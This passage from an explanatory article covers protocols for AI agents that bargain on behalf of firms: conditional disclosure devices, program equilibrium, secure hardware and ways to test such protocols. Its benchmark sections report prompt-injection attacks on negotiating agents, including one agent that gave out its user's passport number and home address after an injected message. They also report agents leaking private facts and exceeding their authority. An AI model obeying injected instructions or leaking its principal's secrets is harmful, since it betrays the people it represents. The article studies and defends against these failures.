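In this example, a simple procedure does as well as any other. Both agents name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average. Each shades its price, but only by a limited amount. In equilibrium, Brook asks for about $476,700, Arden offers about $503,300, and Brook gets $490,000. If Brook's reservation value were $490,000, it would ask for $510,000, more than Arden's offer, and a project worth $40,000 would fail.

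Schottmüller finds that the two sides can do better if they know less about their own values. Suppose that, before pricing the job, each firm learns only whether its reservation value is below $533,000. If both report that it is, each takes $500,000. A firm that reports this has an average reservation value of $467,000, so it expects to gain and has no reason to lie. This rule captures 88.9% of the possible gain, and one with four bands captures 97.5%. Schottmüller also mentions "shuttle diplomacy", in which a mediator goes back and forth, telling each trader a little more about its own value at every visit, and which can complete every worthwhile trade. But a firm that already knew its reservation value was $520,000 would refuse $500,000, so these methods suit firms that haven't yet worked out their reservation values.

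### Devices that disclose on a condition

DiGiovanni and Clifton overcome the limit by letting agents prove their types and make commitments in advance. Each agent simultaneously submits a *device*, a rule that depends on the devices the others submit. The device determines whether the agent proves its type to each counterpart and what the agent does afterwards.

Arden and Brook could both submit the following device:

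- If the counterpart has submitted this same device, prove my reservation value. If the two values total $1,000,000 or less, take mine plus half of what remains.
- Otherwise, prove nothing and turn down the project.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem says which results such devices can sustain. A set of payoffs is an equilibrium outcome if it meets two conditions. Some plan of action must be able to produce it, and for every type of every agent,

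payoff under the plan ≥ the most that type could get while the others punish it.

The punishers must choose their punishment without knowing the type of the agent they are punishing, and that agent doesn't know their types. The converse of the theorem also holds, so every equilibrium meets both conditions.

The proof generalises the device above. If every agent submits the agreed device, they all learn one another's types and can carry out the plan. If one agent submits anything else, the others punish it. By the second condition, it then gets no more than the plan would have given it, so no agent gains by deviating alone.

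The conditions don't include incentive compatibility because the agents can no longer lie. Arden can no longer gain $15,000 by padding its reservation value to collect the payment meant for a firm with higher costs. It can either prove the true figure or submit a different device and lose the deal. The $40,000 project now goes ahead, each firm gains $20,000, and the agents can realise the full 1/6. An earlier theorem by Forges (2013) used similar devices without proof of types, so it still required incentive compatibility, with the losses that brings.

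### Why a deviator must learn nothing

This arrangement would fail if a device proved its owner's figures before checking the counterpart. Suppose Brook's device, less strict than the one above, still accepts any later offer that beats Brook's reservation value. If Arden has learned that value, it offers exactly that much whenever the project is worthwhile. Averaged over all the values Brook might have, this earns Arden $42,250, twice the $21,125 it would expect from the even split. Arden therefore does better by submitting a device that refuses to disclose.

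If Brook's device reveals nothing to a firm that hasn't qualified, Arden has to guess. Its best offer is $465,000, which Brook accepts 32.5% of the time, so Arden's expected gain is 0.325 × $65,000 = $21,125. Arden would gain at least as much by cooperating.

DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that some earlier devices, by Peters and Szentes, disclosed unconditionally and so could sustain fewer outcomes. With more than two agents, those using the agreed device still disclose to one another, because they may need each other's types to coordinate the punishment.

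### How programs avoid waiting for each other

Two agents that each say "I'll disclose if you will" can end up waiting forever. The usual solution is to have each program check what the other is before the exchange begins. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces conditional commitments back to Thomas Schelling in 1956 and to Nigel Howard's work on the Prisoner's Dilemma in 1971. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced *program equilibrium*, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's source code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies of a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself are in equilibrium, even if they play only once.

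This is enough for Arden and Brook if they write the device together. It fails between strangers, because two programs that behave identically don't match if one has an extra comment.

A more tolerant program could simulate its counterpart and cooperate if the counterpart would. But if the counterpart also simulates the program, the simulations could go on forever. In Caspar Oesterheld's solution, which DiGiovanni and Clifton build on, each program cooperates with some small probability ε without running a simulation, and otherwise simulates its counterpart and copies its action. With ε at 5%, the chain of simulations ends after 20 steps on average.

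Private information makes this harder. A program needs the counterpart's type to carry out its part of the plan, so it has to check whether the counterpart would disclose it as well as how the counterpart would act. Each check sets off further checks. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's version, all the programs read the same random numbers, so that all simulations at a given depth stop running further checks together. The programs have no access to their own depth, because a program that did might cooperate in the simulations and defect in the real exchange.

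Cooperating without looking leaves a small opening for cheats. If *u* is the highest payoff in the game, the most an agent can gain by cheating is

*u* × [1/(1 − ε)² − 1].

This is about 11% of *u* when ε is 5%, and 2% when ε is 1%. Using the smaller ε takes much more computing. The simulations are sure to end once the random draws come up "stop" at two depths in a row, which takes about 420 levels on average when ε is 5% and 10,100 when it is 1%.

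### The inspection, worked through

The dispute between the two countries shows what conditional disclosure adds to ordinary evidence. Suppose the territory is worth 1 and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Country 2 would win with probability 0.3 if its army is weak and 0.7 if it is strong, and country 1 believes there is a 1/3 chance that the army is strong. Country 2's expected payoff from fighting is therefore 0.2 if its army is weak and 0.6 if it is strong.

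Country 1 can offer 0.6, which either type would accept, and keep 0.4. Or it can offer 0.2, which only the weak type accepts. Its expected payoff is then

2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.60.

So country 1 offers 0.2, and country 2 goes to war if it is strong. Country 1 will make this low offer whenever it thinks the chance that country 2 has a strong army is below two-thirds.

Inspectors would also discover the weak point. In this example, if country 1 makes a sneak attack on the right place, it gains 0.10 and country 2 loses 0.20. If it attacks the wrong place, it loses 0.15. Guessing between two places would lose it 0.025 on average, so it doesn't attack. After an inspection it would attack, and it would also offer only the 0.6 needed to prevent a war, leaving country 2 with 0.4. Even a proof that revealed nothing except the army's strength would leave country 2 with 0.6, the same as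 fighting.

With conditional devices, country 2 admits the inspectors only if country 1 has bound itself to offer 0.65 to a strong country and 0.2 to a weak one, and never to use what the inspectors learn about the weak point.

| Arrangement | Country 1, on average | Country 2 if weak | Country 2 if strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low offer, no inspection | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60, after a war |
| High offer, no inspection | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
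| Strong country admits inspectors with no protection | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Conditional deal | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.65 |

Without the deal, the two sides would fight a war a third of the time, and the war would destroy 0.2. The deal avoids this loss, and the two sides share the saving. Without proof of strength, the deal would fail, because a weak country 2 would also claim to be strong and collect 0.65.

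Any share between 0.6 and 0.8 for the strong type would leave both sides better off, and the theorem doesn't specify which one to use. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that agents may fail to cooperate at all if their devices are designed to reach different deals that look fair. A protocol therefore has to fix the split before anybody submits a device.

### What designers can build today

Designers can already use four partial substitutes for these devices.

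| Method | Who must be trusted | What a failed deal reveals | What happens if one side stops midway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed commitments | Whoever holds the deposits | Everything in the envelopes that were opened | The side that opened first has disclosed for nothing |
| Rule-following intermediary | Whoever runs it | That the two limits don't overlap | No deal, though a side that quits after a "yes" knows the limits do overlap |
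| Secure hardware | The chip makers, and the people who wrote and checked the program | That the agents didn't agree | A timer runs out and the hardware deletes the session |
| Learned commitments | Whatever enforces the agreed actions | What each agent proposed | Nobody is bound |

**Sealed commitments.** *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) describes the digital version of a sealed envelope. Arden's agent combines its figure with a long random string and sends Brook a scrambled result. Later it sends a key that lets Brook check the figure. The scheme is *hiding* if Brook can't work out the figure from the scrambled version, and *binding* if Arden can't produce a key that opens it to a different figure. The random string is essential when there are few possible figures, because Brook could otherwise scramble all 200 possible reservation values and look for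 a match. Even with the random string, the figure is safe only from a counterpart with limited computing power.

Sealed commitments stop Brook from tailoring its answer to Arden's, but they don't ensure that either answer is true. The agents also can't open their envelopes at exactly the same time. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, a player seals a choice, sees her opponent's choice, and can then open the envelope or destroy it. Destroying it counts as a loss, so she never gains by doing so. Arden and Brook need a similar rule. If Arden opens first and its figures show that the project can't be profitable, Brook would lose $100,000 in later bids by opening its own envelope and would gain nothing. Each firm should therefore leave a deposit of more than $100,000, which it forfeits if it refuses to open.

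**A rule-following intermediary.** Cognizant's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026), written by the technology company's chief AI officer, describes an intermediary called the Arbiter. The buyer's agent states the most its user will pay, the seller submits a sealed bid, and ordinary code, not a language model, determines whether a deal is possible. The buyer must then approve the deal separately before any payment. In the demonstration, a personal agent books a hotel room at one price but fails to book other dates at a lower price.

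This hides each side's limit from the other side's agent and stops a talkative model from committing its user's money. But the Arbiter can't tell whether the stated limits are true, so both sides can still misstate them in their own favor, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's impossibility result still applies.

Repeated questions are a danger here too, since eight yes-or-no answers can reveal the seller's limit among 200 possible prices. The Arbiter restricts repeated negotiations over identical booking conditions, but an agent might avoid this restriction by changing the number of guests. A safer rule would limit each buyer's attempts across all similar bookings. Cognizant calls the Arbiter a "minimum viable implementation" and reports no tests against a hostile agent.

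*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) discusses the danger of a self-interested intermediary and cites work by Akbarpour and Li showing that many standard auction designs fail if the auctioneer can exploit the bids it sees. Publishing the intermediary's code helps only if users can confirm that the intermediary is running it.

**Secure hardware.** A *trusted execution environment* is a protected part of a processor, designed so that even the machine's owner can't read what happens inside. It can issue an *attestation*, a signed proof of which program it is running. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) uses such an environment to let an inventor safely show an idea to an investor before being paid for it.

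Their procedure has the following steps.

1. The inventor and the investor each decide whether to send an agent into the protected environment. If either refuses, nobody discloses anything.
2. The investor gives its agent a maximum budget, and the inventor decides how much of the idea to give its own agent.
3. Inside, the inventor's agent shows the idea to the investor's agent, and they bargain over a price.
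4. If both accept, the hardware releases the idea to the investor and the payment to the inventor.
5. If either exits, or time runs out, the hardware deletes the session.

Suppose the idea is worth $100,000 with the investor's help and $40,000 without it. In the model, the agents split the extra $60,000 evenly, so the inventor gets $70,000 and the investor gets $30,000. Without the hardware, the inventor keeps the idea and the investor gets nothing.

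The budget also limits the damage if an agent makes mistakes. In one case in the paper, the inventor is due 60% of the value and the investor's agent makes random errors in its payments. On a scale where the best possible idea is worth 1, the investor still expects to gain until the errors reach 0.6, compared with 0.4 without a budget limit.

Schlegel and Sun point out that game theory usually assumes players remember everything they have seen, which is reasonable for people. If a buyer's software agent can commit to deleting what it has seen, a seller can show it information and then take that information back. The commitment fails if the agent keeps a hidden copy, so the hardware it runs on has to control every way data can leave. Researchers have extracted secrets from such hardware by timing its memory accesses or observing which parts of memory it uses.

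Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret between hardware from several providers, so that a thief would need to break into several of them. This is safe only if the providers expect to lose more in penalties than they could gain by colluding. An inventor with a very valuable secret should therefore disclose only part of it, even inside the hardware.

They also compare the hardware with purely mathematical methods, such as proofs that a hidden object has some property. A buyer given proof that a machine lifts 10,000 pounds on little gasoline may expect a forklift and receive an elephant, because a correct proof can leave out properties the buyer didn't think to ask about, such as whether the machine needs food. Showing the whole object to an agent that will forget it avoids this problem. A mathematical method might be enough for Arden's reservation value, because the only relevant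 property is a number.

Agents also have to use the protection sensibly. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) asked ten language models to answer an investor's questions about ten inventions and had another model score each answer from 0 to 1 for how much it revealed. Over 2,000 runs, they varied what the agent knew about its surroundings.

| What the agent was told | Average disclosure |
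|---|---|
| It is not in secure hardware | 0.303 |
| It is in secure hardware, with no proof | 0.445 |
| It is in secure hardware, and the attestation check passed | 0.468 |
| It is in secure hardware, and the attestation check failed | 0.091 |

All ten models disclosed less after a failed check than with no check, which is the right response. A successful check raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 0.237 to 0.640 but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 0.569 to 0.163. An unproven claim of security raised average disclosure much more than adding proof did.

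The researchers didn't use real secure hardware, and they assumed that an agent that judges itself safe will disclose more, which may not hold for every model. Still, the results suggest that Arden shouldn't leave this judgement to its agent. Ordinary software can check the attestation and release Arden's figures to the agent only if the check passes. The agent should also have explicit instructions about what to disclose once it is inside.

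In an earlier test by Bottazzi and Park, models playing the board game Diplomacy formed fewer and weaker alliances when they could negotiate under this kind of protection. Bottazzi and Park suspect that the models didn't recognise that they were protected, and ran the later experiment for that reason.

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Ganapathi Subramanian et al., 2025) trains agents to make binding agreements without showing each other their code. In every round, each agent proposes an action for itself, sees the other proposals, and decides whether to commit. If all of them commit, the environment carries out the proposed actions. If any agent declines, they all choose their actions freely.

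In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, two agents that propose A and commit get 3 points each. If either agent declines, both return to the ordinary game, where each chooses B and gets 1. If an agent proposes B, its partner won't commit. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium. Zhu and colleagues report that their agents earned more than agents trained with several other methods.

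This would have helped the agents that agreed on a division of resources and then submitted different purchases, because software would have submitted the agreed purchases for them. It helps much less with private information. Zhu and colleagues' agents all see the same situation, so none has private facts to prove, and each shows its proposal before it knows whether the others will commit. If Arden's agent proposes to take $515,000, Brook's agent learns something about Arden's limit even if the talks then fail.

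### When the theorem's assumptions fail

The theorem applies only when there is evidence for everything that affects the deal. Arden can prove its cost of $420,000 with an auditor's letter, but no document shows that it would refuse a profit below $50,000. The firms could evenly split what remains after their proven costs, for a profit of $100,000 each. But if only $90,000 remained, each would get $45,000, and a firm that insisted on $60,000 would refuse, even if the other would have accepted $20,000. To save that deal, the agents would have to make unprovable claims about their lowest acceptable profits, and the losses that Myerson and Satterthwaite found would return.

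Secure hardware could read the signed instructions that Arden gave its agent, including the lowest profit the agent may accept. That would prove what Arden told its agent, but Arden could have written $80,000 in the instructions just so that the hardware would report it.

Agents also have to be able to read each other's commitment devices. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that a neural network's commitments may be hidden in its parameters, and that agents from different developers may be unable to understand each other's commitments unless the developers coordinate. An agent must also show that the code it has shared controls its behaviour. If private figures are written into that code, sharing it can reveal the information it was meant to protect.

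One suggested answer is to keep the code that sets the strategy separate from the code that holds the private data. Another is a secure box in which copies of the agents inspect each other and report only what their devices allow. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes everything inside. For Arden and Brook, a short program that people at both firms can read would be easier to check than either language model. The models could still handle the conversation while the program held the evidence and applied the split.

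Timing is another weak point, because the theorem assumes that everyone submits a device at once. Suppose Arden can bind itself first to accept nothing below $555,000. Brook can then get at most $445,000, but that still beats no deal, so it gives in. If both firms try this, their demands are incompatible and the project fails. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) drops the assumptions that commitments are simultaneous and that agents reach an equilibrium. In this model, an agent may refuse to look at its counterpart's commitments, so that the counterpart has less to gain by making a demand first. The model leaves out private information, so it doesn't show how a race to commit first would affect disclosure. Arden and Brook can avoid much of that race by sealing their devices as well as their figures, and by letting neither firm bind itself outside the protocol.

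Finally, the agents have to carry out their punishments even when doing so hurts them. The inspection deal needs no special threat, because if the deal fails, country 2 keeps the inspectors out and both sides return to the original game. But devices can make much harsher threats believable. Suppose country 2's device will fight, whatever the offer, unless country 1 agrees to give country 2 a payoff of 0.45 when it is weak and 0.60 when it is strong. Carrying out the threat would leave a weak country 2 with only 0.2, so nobody would believe the threat without the device. With the device, country 1 expects 2/3 × 0.6 + 1/3 × 0.2 = 0.47 from refusing and 0.50 from agreeing. It agrees, and gets less than the 0.60 it would have had if nobody could make binding commitments.

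This is also an equilibrium under the theorem, and country 1 can't escape it by declining to use a device, because country 2's device can punish that too. Before a firm joins a scheme like this, it should compare the proposed plan with what it would get from ordinary bargaining. Arden and Brook can protect themselves by agreeing that the only penalty for refusing to take part is that the talks end. A mild penalty also makes honest mistakes less harmful, such as when one firm's agent submits last month's version of the device and the two no longer match.

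## Testing a protocol before relying on it

A rehearsal makes it easy to catch two versions of a device that no longer match, before the mismatch becomes expensive in a real negotiation. Arden and Brook can rehearse with invented firms. They might write 200 cases, each with two columns of private facts, and run the protocol on all of them. Because they wrote the facts, they can check everything the agents said. Some cases should have no worthwhile deal, because otherwise an agent that agrees to everything would get a perfect score.

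### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Outcome for each side | The payment minus the reservation value, for each firm separately |
| Joint gain | The two outcomes added together, as a share of the most the case allowed |
| Leakage | The excess leakage of each secret |
| False claims | The share of claims that contradict the sender's private facts, and the share of agreements the sender then broke |
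| Failed deals | Worthwhile projects that ended without a deal, kept apart from bad ones the agents rightly refused |
| Readability | The share of disclosures and promises that a person can list correctly from the log |

Testing readability requires human readers. The firms give two people the log and the dictionary, but not the private facts, and ask each to write down what each side disclosed, promised and refused to answer. If the log contains 20 disclosures and a reader lists 18, of which 15 are right, the reader has missed five and invented three. If the two readers disagree, the messages are ambiguous, even if one reader scored well.

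### What to compare it with

These figures mean little without baselines. Arden and Brook need at least three: silence, full disclosure and free conversation.

A protocol in which agents disclose almost nothing can be hard to beat. Suppose each agent privately accepts or rejects a standard contract that pays each firm $500,000, and learns only whether both accepted. If each firm's reservation value is equally likely to be anywhere from $400,000 to $600,000, both agents accept a quarter of the time, and the firms then gain an average of $100,000 between them. That comes to $25,000 per negotiation. Myerson and Satterthwaite's result implies that no procedure relying on unprovable claims can average more than about $28,100 here. Adding questions and stages can therefore gain the firms at most about $3,100 per negotiation, unless the agents also provide evidence for their claims, and a few leaks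 could easily cost more than that.

For full disclosure, the firms write both columns of facts into both agents' instructions. With perfect bargaining, the agents would complete every worthwhile project and gain an average of $33,300. But half of all cases have no worthwhile deal. If each firm loses $100,000 in later bids in those cases, the average combined loss across all cases is $100,000. This baseline shows the available gain and the cost of getting it by the crudest method.

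The firms should test free conversation with the same models, cases and message limit as the protocol. They can then change one element at a time. They might first fix the order of topics but leave the wording free, then add the form, then evidence, then conditional disclosure, running every case after each change. If they changed several elements at once, they couldn't tell which one helped, as happened when fixed fields replaced free text in meeting scheduling.

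Some elements work only in combination. For example, a device that releases proof of Arden's costs when a condition is met does nothing if Arden has no proof to give. The firms should therefore also start from the finished protocol and remove one element at a time. They should run every case twice, with a different agent speaking first each time, because a protocol can raise the joint gain while giving all the increase to the second speaker.

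The firms should set the pass marks before they start testing. An engineer who tries twenty versions and reports the best one may have picked a version that did well by chance.

### Putting a price on a sentence

A leakage score doesn't measure how much money a leak costs Arden. Arden can measure this by running the same negotiation twice and adding one revealing sentence the second time. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) introduces SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a benchmark designed for this. In it, an AI agent negotiates for a person over something like a refund, a medical bill or a used item. The counterpart's offers follow fixed rules, so the counterpart always responds the same way to the same actions by the agent.

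The counterpart has a cap, the best terms it will currently give. It starts with a poor offer and closes a fixed fraction of the gap to the cap each time the agent refuses or counters. Relevant evidence, such as a receipt, raises the cap. If the agent states its user's reservation value, the counterpart offers exactly that and stops conceding. If the agent reveals a weakness, such as a deadline, the counterpart gives up at most half the amount above the user's limit.

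Liu scores each deal by

surplus = (terms agreed − reservation value) ÷ (best terms available − reservation value).

Arden's reservation value is $470,000, and Brook could pay up to $560,000. Suppose Arden's agent normally gets $533,000, which is $63,000 of the $90,000 surplus, or a share of 0.70. If the agent adds "we can't go below $470,000" and gets exactly $470,000, Arden's share is zero, and the added sentence has cost Arden $63,000.

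Liu found the same drop, from 0.70 to zero, with a careful rule-based agent. But the zero results from how the counterpart works, so it shows the loss from disclosing a limit to an opponent that exploits it fully. According to Liu, current language models often fail to exploit a limit they have learned. Arden could repeat the replay against a less exploitative counterpart and treat the two results as a range.

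Liu also tried this with two small language models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3.5 4B, by adding the sentence to their first message without telling them. When the runs with and without the sentence both ended in a deal, and the agent hadn't disclosed its limit on its own, the sentence lowered the surplus by 0.30 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen. Across all cases, the drops were 0.21 and 0.12, partly because the agent had already disclosed its limit in up to 42% of the original runs. The sentence also made deals less likely, by 18 percentage points for Gemma and 11 for Qwen, so comparing only completed deals in a replay would miss part of the harm.

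Agents can reveal their limits almost in passing. One Gemma agent was offered a $140 credit on an internet bill. It replied that its client would settle for $165 but would file a complaint if they couldn't agree on at least $145, and it got $145.

### Which tactics worked

The benchmark has 252 situations, and the counterpart plays each in seven ways. Liu counts a negotiation as a *faithful success* if the agent reaches the right outcome without accepting terms below its user's limit, exceeding its authority or disclosing protected information.

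| Tactic | What the counterpart does | Faithful success | Change in breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Concedes steadily | 38% | Baseline |
| Lowballing | Starts far away and concedes slowly | 30% | +6 points |
| Stonewalling | Falsely claims that its offer is final | 29% | +3 |
| Extraction | Invents a reason to ask for a private fact | 35% | +4 |
| False urgency | Claims that the offer is about to expire | 37% | +1 |
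| Prompt injection | Puts instructions to the agent in its message | 25% | +16 |
| False authority | Invents a law or policy that limits its offer | 38% | 0 |

Among stonewalling, false urgency, false authority and injection, only injection had an effect on breaches that could not be due to chance. In one case, a Gemma agent gave out its user's passport number and home address because a message claimed that an automated compliance check required them.

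Liu tested 17 open-weight models released in 2025 and 2026, none larger than 120 billion parameters, and ran them with little or no reasoning. Their faithful success rates ranged from 6% to 75%, and Gemma 4 26B did best. The rule-based agent reached 92%, though its rules relied on knowledge of how the cases had been made. Models that reached more deals usually had more faithful successes, but 48% of the 13,755 agreements involved at least one breach. The study included no frontier models, so the rates may be very different for the agents Arden and Brook would use.

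Attempts to fix one model, Qwen3.5 9B, show why the test plan has to count both leaks and failed deals. Long instructions about loyalty and secrecy cut the share of negotiations with a disclosure from 54% to 35%, but they also cut agreements from 59% to 26%, and faithful success fell from 30% to 23%. A program designed to block unauthorised agreements did that well but didn't prevent disclosures, because it didn't read the messages.

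The benchmark doesn't count what an agent reveals through its pattern of offers. An agent that drops its price by $20,000, then $10,000, then $5,000 shows its counterpart roughly where it will stop, and a form with a price field allows this as easily as free text does. Arden's leakage test should therefore show the observer the offers as well as the words.

### Groups, costs and internal messages

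Liu's benchmark has one agent facing one scripted opponent. Three others cover situations it leaves out.

*MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati et al., 2025) placed three to seven agents in a negotiation where the private facts affect the solution, so agents can't just ignore them. In one version, the instructions named the facts to protect and the penalty for revealing them. In the other, the agents had to work out for themselves which facts were sensitive.

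| Model | Private facts leaked, agents not told what to protect | Agents told |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% |
| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 56.0% |

Most of these leaks were hints, not outright statements, and GPT-5 judged what counted as a leak. The models all date from 2025 or earlier. A bigger worry for Arden is that no model's agents reached agreement in more than 13.5% of negotiations, so they usually gave information away without getting a deal. Some models did much of their leaking by the second or third round, while GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick leaked later. A test that stops after two rounds could therefore rank the models wrongly.

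*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measures what cooperating agents lose by keeping information private. Five agents with private calendars had to schedule a series of meetings, moving existing appointments where necessary. Some appointments were more disruptive to move than others. The researchers tested language models as well as older scheduling programs that exchange only messages of predefined types. These programs are closer to a staged protocol than anything else in the benchmarks.

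| Program | What the agents send | Meetings scheduled | Avoidable cost | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMAP | The cost of every slot, to the organiser | 100% | 0.32 | 12.40 |
| DSM, set for good schedules | Broad sets of possible slots | 99.1% | 0.46 | 23.55 |
| SD-MAP | Replies to proposed slots only | 63.1% | 3.64 | 0.08 |
| DSM, set for privacy | Narrow sets of possible slots | 48.9% | 2.08 | 0.00 |

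Leakage here is how far an observer's beliefs about the other calendars move from an even guess. The programs that revealed almost nothing failed to schedule many meetings. But DSM's broad offers leaked nearly twice as much as IMAP's complete lists and led to slightly worse schedules, so the amount disclosed doesn't by itself determine how well a protocol works.

Seven language models, most of them current when the benchmark appeared in May 2026, scheduled between 77% and 84% of meetings in the same games. Their leakage can't be compared with the programs', because Zou and colleagues estimated it by asking the agents how their beliefs had changed. Among the models, GPT-5.4 Mini leaked little but had the highest avoidable cost and divided it most unevenly. It mentioned its own costs or constraints much less often than the others did (6.3% against 29.2%), so its partners lacked the information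 they needed to divide the cost fairly. Llama 4 Maverick leaked even less and divided the cost most evenly, so privacy and fairness don't always conflict. The benchmark assumes that agents tell the truth about their calendars, but Arden and Brook can't assume the same about prices.

A test can also miss leaks if it checks only the final output. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) examined systems in which one agent hands parts of a task to others. In one healthcare workflow, the final appointment confirmation leaked nothing, but the message one agent had sent another to arrange the appointment contained the patient's complete medical record.

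Over 4,979 runs with models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sensitive facts appeared in 27.2% of final outputs, 68.8% of messages between agents and 46.7% of shared memories. Sensitive facts leaked somewhere in 68.9% of runs, and checking only the final output would have missed three in five of those runs. El Yagoubi and colleagues use a strict definition, under which passing on an unnecessary fact counts as a leak even if it never leaves the company. This standard is reasonable for Arden if it has one agent for pricing and another for talking to Brook, because the second can't be tricked into revealing a cost figure it never received.

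### Agents acting for people

Trials with real users add a problem that benchmarks can't show, which is that people may not notice when their agent does badly.

Anthropic ran four copies of Project Deal, its market among 69 employees. In two copies, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku on average as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer. The median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

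The employees hardly noticed the difference between the models. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of those two copies and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. A firm therefore can't judge whether a protocol works by how satisfied its staff are. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no detectable difference to its prices. If two firms use different models, they can't learn which of them will lose from a test with the same model on both sides.

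Anthropic's sequel, *Project Swap* (2026), was a book exchange in which employees in six offices each gave away a book, and agents traded on their behalf after a short chat about what they liked to read. When an agent and its user ranked the same ten books, they agreed on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The market fell short mostly because the agents had too little information about their users, although they traded well. When Anthropic reran the trading with other models and instructions, the choice of model again mattered more than the instructions. Before blaming a protocol for a bad deal, Arden should check that its agent has the right figures. An agent working from a mistaken limit of $500,000 will turn down good offers even if the protocol's stages work well.

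These were friendly markets among colleagues. The MIT negotiation competition was less friendly, and a firm that chose an agent from it based only on results might have picked the one that tricked its opponents into revealing private information.

These trials give Arden and Brook a baseline for judging a protocol and good reasons to want one. But because nearly all the agents talked freely, the results can't show that a particular set of stages would do better.

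### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the firms run their protocol 50 times and nothing leaks. If the true leak rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. The highest rate that would still produce 50 clean trials at least one time in twenty is given by

(1 − *p*)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 5.8%.

Fifty trials without a leak are therefore compatible with a true leak rate of nearly 6%. If a leak costs $100,000, leaks at that rate would cost an average of $5,800 per negotiation, more than half of the $10,500 that staging gained each firm in the first example.

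To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the firms need

ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 299 trials,

all of them clean. A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of clean trials.

A good protocol can easily fail this test. If its true leak rate is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 trials without a leak. The firms could instead plan for 473 trials and allow one leak, which supports the same claim. They have to choose the number of trials beforehand, because adding trials until the result looks good makes a bad protocol more likely to pass.

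The trials also have to be independent. If the firms write 50 cases and run each six times, they have 300 trials, but an agent that handles a case safely once will probably do so again. If it always did, the 300 trials would count as only 50, and the possible rate would be 6%. Liu allows for this by treating all seven versions of a situation as one unit when estimating uncertainty. Repeats are still worth running, since one model obeyed injected instructions in 57%, 46% and 47% of cases over three runs of the same test.

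### Counterparts that adapt

Even 299 independent trials support a claim only about counterparts like those tested. A real counterpart will choose whatever approach works.

An average across tactics hides how much the results vary between them. Gemma 4 12B had an average faithful success rate of 62% over Liu's seven tactics, but its rate was 71% against a cooperative counterpart and 38% against one that used prompt injection. A hostile firm that discovered the difference would use injection every time, so Arden should judge the protocol by its success rate against the tactic it handles worst.

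An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of extracting the secret, 69 attempts give the attacker an even chance of succeeding at least once. This assumes it learns nothing from its failures. If it can see which messages drew a refusal and which drew a hint, its chance of success per attempt will rise.

The firms should therefore pay people, or use another AI agent, to try to break the protocol. The attackers should get the form, the dictionary and the logs of earlier attempts, and change their approach after every failure. The firms can record how many attempts it takes to produce the first leak. They should also hold back some attackers until the final test, because a protocol patched against one group's attacks may still be vulnerable to others. If nobody breaks it, the firms know that these attackers failed in the time they had, which is useful but doesn't establish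 a leak rate. They need to repeat the exercise whenever either side changes its model.

Testing is least important where the format itself limits what can be disclosed. A field that accepts only "yes" or "no" can't carry a passport number, whatever the attacker writes, so 299 trials aren't needed to confirm it. The attackers' time is better spent on whatever the firms haven't restricted, such as notes, refusals, reply times and the sequence of offers.

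### What a failure points to

| Sign of failure | Design choice to reconsider |
|---|---|
| Honest agents miss worthwhile deals | The list of facts each side needs, which may be too short or too vague |
| Agents pad their figures until deals fail | How claims earn belief: evidence, a different question or a penalty for lying |
| Joint gain rises but one firm's outcome falls | Who speaks first, the order of the facts and the rule for splitting the gain |
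| Counterparts often leave just after the most sensitive stage | The size of the steps, the deposits and what each side holds back until the end |
| An observer learns a lot from refusals or delays | Fixed reply times and a single message for every refusal |
| Agents agree on figures and then submit others | Numbered proposals, with software that copies or enforces the agreed figures |
| Two readers give different accounts of the same log | The dictionary, and how much free text the form allows |
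| An injected instruction gets a secret out | Whether an agent that reads free text should have that secret at all |
| Results get worse with another developer's model | Conventions the agents shared by habit, which the protocol should state |

The first two signs both appear in the results as worthwhile projects that ended without a deal. The firms can tell them apart by rerunning the failed cases with both agents' answers replaced by the true ones. If the deals now go through, the agents were misreporting. If they still fail, the protocol isn't giving the agents the information they need.
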